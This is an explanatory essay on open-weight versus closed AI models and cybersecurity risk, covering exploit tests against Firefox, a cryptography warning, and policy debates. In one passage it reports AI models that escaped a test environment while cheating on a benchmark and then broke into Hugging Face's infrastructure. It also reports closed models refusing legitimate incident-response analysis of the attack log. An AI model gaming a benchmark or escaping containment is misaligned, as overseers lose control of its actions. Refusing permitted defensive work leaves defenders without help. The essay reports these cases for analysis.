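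The $1,000 excludes preparation. Epoch AI spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work overall, including early tests and a realistic offline environment for the attacks. A real attacker would also have to do some of this preparation, but only once. The six successes were not fully independent, because the attacks on the most recent versions also relied on a second, unpublished flaw. Epoch AI reported that flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it on October 27, so attacks of this kind should now be harder.

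Epoch AI also spent about $100,000 on similar attempts against Google's Chrome, but they failed. Ament and colleagues don't find this very reassuring, because such attempts might succeed with better instructions or a stronger open-weight model.

Firefox was one of Glasswing's clearest successes, and five months later a model that anyone could download broke into six consecutive versions of it. The 271 fixes were still worth making, but new code keeps introducing flaws, and each public fix opens another patch gap. A head start lets defenders fix old flaws before attackers get the same tools. It can't shorten a patch gap that opens after those tools are public, and a project that fixes more flaws will have more of these gaps unless it also ships its updates sooner.

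Firefox and Chrome have both moved to weekly updates. Since GLM-5.3 needed less than two days, Ament and colleagues want developers to go further, for instance by keeping security fixes private until they are ready to release. Keeping source code secret may not be enough, because Anthropic has shown that Mythos can work backwards from fixes to Windows, whose source code is private. Epoch AI has not tried this with an open-weight model.

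### Would an open-weight Mythos have been "fine"?

On October 6, more than a month after GLM-5.3's weights came out, Nathan Lambert argued in the newsletter Interconnects that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos as an open-weight model in April. He reasoned that GLM-5.3 had crossed the same threshold and that little had visibly changed since. He expected more security incidents, but as an existing trend speeding up rather than a sudden jump in risk. He thought people who had predicted a disaster from open weights had made a testable prediction and were about to be proved wrong.

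A run of critical vulnerability disclosures in late October became known as "Black October". It included one called PHP2Shell and another in GitLab, a service where programmers store and manage code. The Wall Street Journal reported that security incident responders were under strain.

On October 30, Lambert (2026) partly revised his view in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* He still largely stood by the argument but was "nervous about it", and he was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word for a forced and expensive change in how the whole industry handles software. He gave more credit to those in AI safety who had warned of a new era of instability, but still objected to stronger language, such as podcast host Rob Wiblin's April warning that Mythos in the hands of criminals or hostile states would be "an actual disaster". Lambert also noted that an exploit like Epoch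 AI's is only one step in an attack, because the attacker still has to get people to visit the page.

The quiet September is evidence against the idea that open weights at this level would bring down essential services within weeks. It is much weaker evidence about what an open release of Mythos in April would have done. By the time attackers could download GLM-5.3, Mozilla had fixed its 271 flaws, other Glasswing partners had had months to work on theirs, and companies everywhere had heard the warning. An open-weight Mythos would have reached attackers before any of that. A quiet September is what one would expect whether the head start worked or the danger had been exaggerated all along.

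Black October is also hard to interpret. Defenders with better tools are supposed to find and report more flaws, so a surge in disclosures could be a sign of success. Any of closed models, open-weight models or more people looking for flaws could have caused it. Lambert took the strain on responders as a sign that the system was working.

Attacks would be more direct evidence, but attackers who run a model on their own machines leave no records with its developer. Blanco found no serious attack publicly attributed to GLM-5.3 by October 6, but its use may have gone undetected. Axios reported in August that researchers at the company Dream had found open-source AI agents used in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. That was before GLM-5.3's weights were public, and an open-source agent can run on a closed model, so the report doesn't establish that open weights played a part.

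Researchers can't directly measure what the head start achieved, because they can't compare 2026 with a version of the year in which Anthropic published the weights in April. They could partly estimate the effect by comparing attacks on software that partners had worked on through Glasswing with attacks on similar software that they had not. This comparison would be imperfect because Anthropic chose partners whose software was unusually important, and attackers also prefer important targets.

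### The cryptography warning of December 2026

The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 5, 2026) reported that each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government first. They have not named the algorithms, and they are withholding both their methods and the models. They say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer US "post-quantum" standards, designed to withstand future quantum computers. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid (The Record, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...*, December 2026).

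Both companies brought forward their own switch to the post-quantum standards to the first half of 2027. If open-weight models trail in hacking by the four to seven months that AISI measured, they would catch up between early April and early July 2027, counting from December 5. If the companies finish at the end of June, they would be done a few days before open-weight models catch up with a seven-month lag, but almost three months after with a four-month lag.

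The hacking lag may be a poor guide here, because finding a weakness in the mathematics of encryption takes a different skill from breaking into a browser. Rivals could take longer than usual to catch up, since secrecy rules out distillation and leaves them no published method to copy. But the models existed before the statement, so the lag began before December 5. Rivals also now know that there is something to find, and if two companies found weaknesses separately, a third might too.

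Withholding the weights protects less in this case than it did with Mythos Preview. An attacker who learns the method may not need the model, so one leaked document could end the head start even if the weights stayed secure.

The companies' dates cover only their own systems. On December 2, the US National Security Agency urged operators of the country's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their switch, according to The Record. Banks, hospitals and software makers have to plan their own switch without being told which of their algorithms are weak.

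## What does withholding weights cost, and would openness protect society better?

One drawback of secrecy is that banks and hospitals have to plan around an encryption weakness nobody will describe to them. Critics of withholding weights point to other drawbacks, and some think open weights would protect society better. The most prominent critics object to governments restricting open weights, or to closed models that defenders can't get or that refuse to help them, but they don't ask companies to publish their best models.

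### Defenders without access

The security researcher Joshua Saxe made the second complaint in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, published a week after GLM-5.2 came out. He argued that hackers who used the best models had until then needed to keep opening fake accounts. The AI companies also logged everything the hackers did, so being caught once could expose their methods and targets. By his account, GLM-5.2 gave hackers a nearly as capable model that they could run privately on eight data-center chips and fine-tune never to refuse. Meanwhile, defenders were denied Mythos, which runs on servers that staff monitor for misuse around the clock. Saxe wants the best closed models to reach defenders and the companies that build their security products, even if some attackers also get access.

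This is a reason against narrow managed access, but it also partly supports keeping weights private, because any deterrent effect from logging depends on the developer running the model. Saxe infers that logging deterred attackers but gives no figures.

Over a weekend in July 2026, an AI agent system broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models, and left a log of more than 17,000 events. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how staff first gave the log to closed models, which Fortune (2026) identified as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The models' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The team then ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and finished in hours what would usually take days. This also kept the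 stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company.

The intruders were OpenAI models that had escaped a test environment while trying to cheat on a benchmark, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), so keeping weights private does not protect against an accident at the company that holds them.

Hugging Face has a stake in open weights, but it said the episode was not an argument against safeguards on closed models. A developer can fix this kind of refusal without publishing weights by giving verified defenders a version that refuses less. OpenAI already offers GPT-5.4-Cyber to qualifying defenders. Companies would have to enroll before an attack, since they can't wait for approval during a breach. They would also still be sending confidential logs to someone else's servers. To avoid that, they need a model they can run themselves, though not necessarily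 the newest. GLM-5.2 was good enough for this job even though it was about four months behind the best closed models at hacking.

Wider access achieves little if defenders can't use what they get. In *Beyond Glasswing*, Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) compare managed access to a pandemic lockdown, which buys time to make and distribute vaccines. China kept Covid-19 out for about two years, but too few of its elderly took the vaccine, and many people died when the restrictions ended.

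Ee and Kraprayoon worry most about hospitals, water and power utilities, and ports. These organizations underinvest in security and can't match the salaries banks offer, and security vendors see little profit in serving them. Ee and Kraprayoon want governments to decide which defenders to help first, pay for tools that a utility can run without interrupting service, and send engineers to install them. One US program is already spending more than $40 million on automated patching for hospitals, and one of its teams is building simulated hospitals to test the tools in.

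Ee and Kraprayoon support managed access but acknowledge that it delays useful products, divides organizations into those with access and those without, and makes a developer's claims about its model hard to check. Open release would ease all three problems, though it would do little for a hospital that has nobody to install the software.

### Power and outside scrutiny

In July 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 nearly matched the leading American models at a fraction of the cost, and some US officials considered acting against Chinese open-weight models. On July 24, technology companies responded with an open letter on Microsoft's site, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). More than 270 companies and organizations had signed it by August 3. They asked policymakers to give startups and researchers more computing power, pay for shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions"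 on open models. They also wanted the law to treat distillation as a normal technique and punish only its unlawful uses.

The signatories argued that a few closed models would concentrate power and become single points of failure, which could be breached or go wrong in ways outsiders could not detect. With open weights, many researchers could look for problems and build safeguards. They conceded that developers lose control of weights after release, but said defenders need models as capable as those the attackers have.

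Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) similarly warns that a handful of dominant closed developers could capture their regulators and keep new companies out. It also points out that models running on a user's own device avoid delays and outages, which matters for uses such as rescue drones.

Public weights help outside researchers, but some research requires more than weights. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) says that several kinds of safety research require weights, and that models must stay available so that others can repeat experiments. Closed developers regularly retire old models. But tracing a model's biases, or checking whether it saw the test questions during training, also requires the training data, which open-weight developers rarely publish. Closed developers can also admit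 outside inspectors. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House group called the SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. Auditors hired by the company are less independent than researchers who download public weights, but they can see more if the company allows it.

Most of the signatories would gain from cheap, plentiful models. Nvidia, whose chief executive led the effort, sells chips to whoever runs the models. Cloud companies rent out the computers, and software companies want to pay less for AI. Lambert's newsletter, Interconnects, also signed, as did Mozilla and Palo Alto Networks, both early users of Mythos Preview. More surprisingly, Google and OpenAI signed too. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) noted that this left Anthropic alone in defending a business model all three depend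 on. Google and OpenAI gave up little by signing, since the letter opposes government restrictions and commits nobody to publishing a frontier model.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in a company post on July 27. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He argued that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would not stop criminals from using them. He proposed tighter controls on selling advanced chips to China, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory pre-release safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He said the tests would work only if China took part.

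Amodei agreed with much of the letter but disputed that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. His example was biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while defending against it would take years at best.

All three proposals could help Anthropic's business. The first two would slow Chinese competitors, and the third could keep rival open-weight models off the market if they failed the tests. Amodei says protecting American AI companies has never been his goal. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that David Sacks, a White House adviser, had already accused the leading closed developers of wanting the government to eliminate their open competitors. Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *Open Questions On Open Weights* called Anthropic's statement ambiguous because the industry expected open-weight models to have dangerous hacking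 abilities within a year. If they do, praise for harmless open-weight models leaves Anthropic's position on the best ones unclear.

Neither the signatories nor Amodei wants a ban, and both accept that nobody can recall published weights. They disagree about the burden of proof. The signatories want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", while Amodei wants tests before anyone has been harmed.

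### How much danger would a release add?

Marginal risk is the harm a release adds beyond what existing tools make possible. A model that explains a pathogen adds little risk if the same explanation is on Wikipedia. Kapoor and colleagues developed the idea into a six-step assessment in 2024. The assessor names the threat and the likely attackers, then works out how much risk exists without open models and how well current defenses handle it. After that, the assessor looks for evidence of added risk, asks how easily defenses could adapt, and lists the assumptions behind the answer.

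Kapoor and colleagues applied their risk assessment framework to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six incomplete, including the cybersecurity analysis by Seger and colleagues. Those six studies had not shown an increase in risk, though their conclusions could still be right. In their own assessments, Kapoor and colleagues found that open image models had clearly added to the harm from fake sexual images of real people by making such images much easier for non-experts to produce. They judged the added risk from automated discovery of software flaws to be low, because they knew of no evidence that attackers had used open models successfully for this and because defenders could use the same tools.

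The 2024 judgment about software explicitly assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defense. The last assumption looks doubtful, because by late 2026 a downloadable model could build working attacks on Firefox in under two days. Defenders will keep better access only if somebody gives them better tools than attackers have, which is the purpose of a head start.

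Any estimate of marginal risk also depends on what others have already released. In July 2025, OpenAI delayed gpt-oss for more safety tests, in which it trained the model to perform malicious tasks. It published the weights after concluding that the model was not "substantially" more dangerous than existing ones. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that this standard shifts as new models are released. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released similarly capable models without comparable evaluations, and those became part of the next developer's comparison. Ten successive releases, each 5% more dangerous than what was already available, could all meet this standard, but together they would raise the danger by about 63%.

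Waiting to learn more has some value because a developer can publish closed weights later but can't recall open ones. Suppose a model would bring one unit of benefit a month for two years before newer models replace it, with a 5% chance of also causing 200 units of harm. On these invented numbers, publishing at once is worth 24 − 0.05 × 200 = 14. Waiting four months gives up four units of benefit. If the developer finds out in that time whether the model is dangerous, and publishes only if it is safe, waiting is worth 0.95 × 20 = 19. If the possible harm is only 50 units, publishing at once is worth 21.5, which is more than the 19 from waiting.

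The case for waiting weakens if the tests miss the danger, or if a rival publishes an equally dangerous model during the four months. It also depends on the developer publishing the weights once the model looks safe, and a company that earns money from private weights has a reason never to judge the model safe.

### Resilience and delay

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who both worked on the marginal-risk paper, argue in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that governments should concentrate on resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They oppose what they call extraordinary interventions. They consider a measure more extraordinary the more it restricts people before any harm has occurred, burdens companies instead of the criminals who misuse their products, and bypasses normal lawmaking.

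They think restrictions on AI would have to keep growing. Nuclear nonproliferation had a physical bottleneck in enriched uranium, but others can match a frontier model within months. To stop that, a government would need to license models, restrict open weights and perhaps control where researchers travel. They recall that the US government once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who released some. It later dropped most of those restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

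Their best example of openness helping defense is the fuzzer, a program that bombards software with unusual inputs to make it fail. Fuzzers have been free for years and find flaws on a scale no person can match. Defenders gained more from them than attackers did, partly because defenders have deeper access to their own systems. But the comparison fits finding flaws better than exploiting them, and GLM-5.3 could do both.

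Kapoor and Narayanan say that restricting access might help in the short run and that voluntary tests before release could give defenders more time. They also expect a rough transition for schools, hospitals and power grids. Their main objection is to governments relying on restrictions, so it does not apply to a company that chooses to keep its own weights private.

Delay can still draw political attention away from resilience. As the essay points out, a president can restrict a few companies with one order, while resilience needs laws, money and cooperation among many agencies. Officials might treat a few months of private weights as a solution and do nothing else.

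Better institutions and the head start from withholding weights work together. If a defense takes ten months, a four-month head start leaves society exposed for six months. Better institutions that halve the work would leave it exposed for five, and both together would leave it exposed for one. If a defense takes three years, halving the work shortens the exposure by 18 months and the head start shortens it by four, so resilience matters far more.

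Alexander starts from a similar point but is neutral on open weights and opposes spending political effort on a ban now. He estimates that closed models have stayed about six months ahead of open ones for several years. If an open-weight model were going to become dangerous by acting against human control, closed models would reach that level first, giving people six months to prepare. He also argues that the public resists precautions before a disaster and demands them afterwards, so a serious hacking wave would bring restrictions quickly enough to prevent a collapse.

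He is less sure about biological attacks. He notes that most bioterrorists have killed nobody, and he expects AI to make attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, so that a small attack would serve as a warning. But such attacks are rare and AI is advancing fast, so he acknowledges that a large attack might come without a small one first.

His six months exist only because the leading companies keep their weights private, so his case against a ban relies on them doing so voluntarily. A ban passed after the first attack could prevent only later releases, and only in countries that enforced it. Copies of the model that people had already downloaded would stay on their computers.

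### Options between open and closed

A developer could promise to publish the weights after a fixed delay, as Z.ai did with a two-week delay for GLM-5.3. Everyone then knows the deadline, and users eventually get the model. But the date doesn't depend on whether defenders have finished their work. And if the delay is longer than the two to eight months rivals have recently needed to catch up, the extra time gives up the benefits of openness without protecting anyone.

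Another approach is to set stricter conditions for more capable models. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes that developers publish weights only after showing that a model is safe enough for the conditions at the time. Small models would face few obstacles, which matters because open models vary so much in size. Among the ten most downloaded text-generating models on Hugging Face, some were about 400 times larger than others. For risky fields, the paper suggests giving weights only to verified users. But weights shared this way can leak, as those of Meta's first LLaMA model did. License terms are also weak protection, since Chinese military researchers allegedly used Meta's models although the license forbade it.

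Developers could instead keep harmful knowledge out of the model, either by filtering dangerous material from the training data or by trying to erase the knowledge after training, which researchers call unlearning. Removing refusals from such a model would not restore knowledge it never had. Critics say unlearning either damages useful abilities or fails against someone determined to get around it, but Özcan and colleagues think it is too early to give up on it. A user who has the filtered material can still train the model on it. Filtering probably suits biology better than hacking, because a developer can leave out papers on dangerous viruses more easily than it can separate material on how to attack software from ordinary programming. Amodei mentions research by AE Studio and Anthropic on training models in modules, which he thinks might make open weights safer.

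In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) argues that the US should make safer open-weight models a national priority, since most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese. That would give users a safer alternative, but attackers would still choose whichever model helped them most.

### American and Chinese rules in December 2026

No US federal law bars companies from publishing frontier weights. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reported in mid-October that the government had not put Chinese open-weight developers on the Entity List, its trade blacklist, and was relying on narrower measures such as bans on government purchases.

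In August, the Trump administration reportedly exempted American open-weight models from its voluntary review of new frontier models (Hess, 2026, *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*). By December 4, Hashim and colleagues were describing the administration's approach as, in effect, approval before release, and it is unclear whether the exemption still applies.

Three bills in Congress would go further. Each would create a Commerce Department regulator with the power to block dangerous models, and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a license before any advanced model is released. Dille (2026) reported on December 2, in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*, that the Business Software Alliance is urging lawmakers to preserve access to open weights. Courts may also affect the rules, because it is unsettled whether weights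 count as speech under the First Amendment. Vagle (2026) argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that any licensing system should include free-speech protections whether or not they do.

On October 16, China proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers overseas deployment of models that contain restricted technology, but not use of those models through a programming interface. Technology that is already public would be exempt, and open-source exports would get simpler licensing. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), from the state-run newspaper Global Times, reports that the draft would prohibit exporting the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data. The list is not final, but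 EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) reports that exporters have had to register some transfers in advance since October 16.

Beijing's stated aims are to protect national security and keep core technology at home, not to give foreign defenders time to patch. But because the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, slow export licensing in Beijing could lengthen defenders' head start more than an American law could. Simpler licensing for open-source exports would shorten it.
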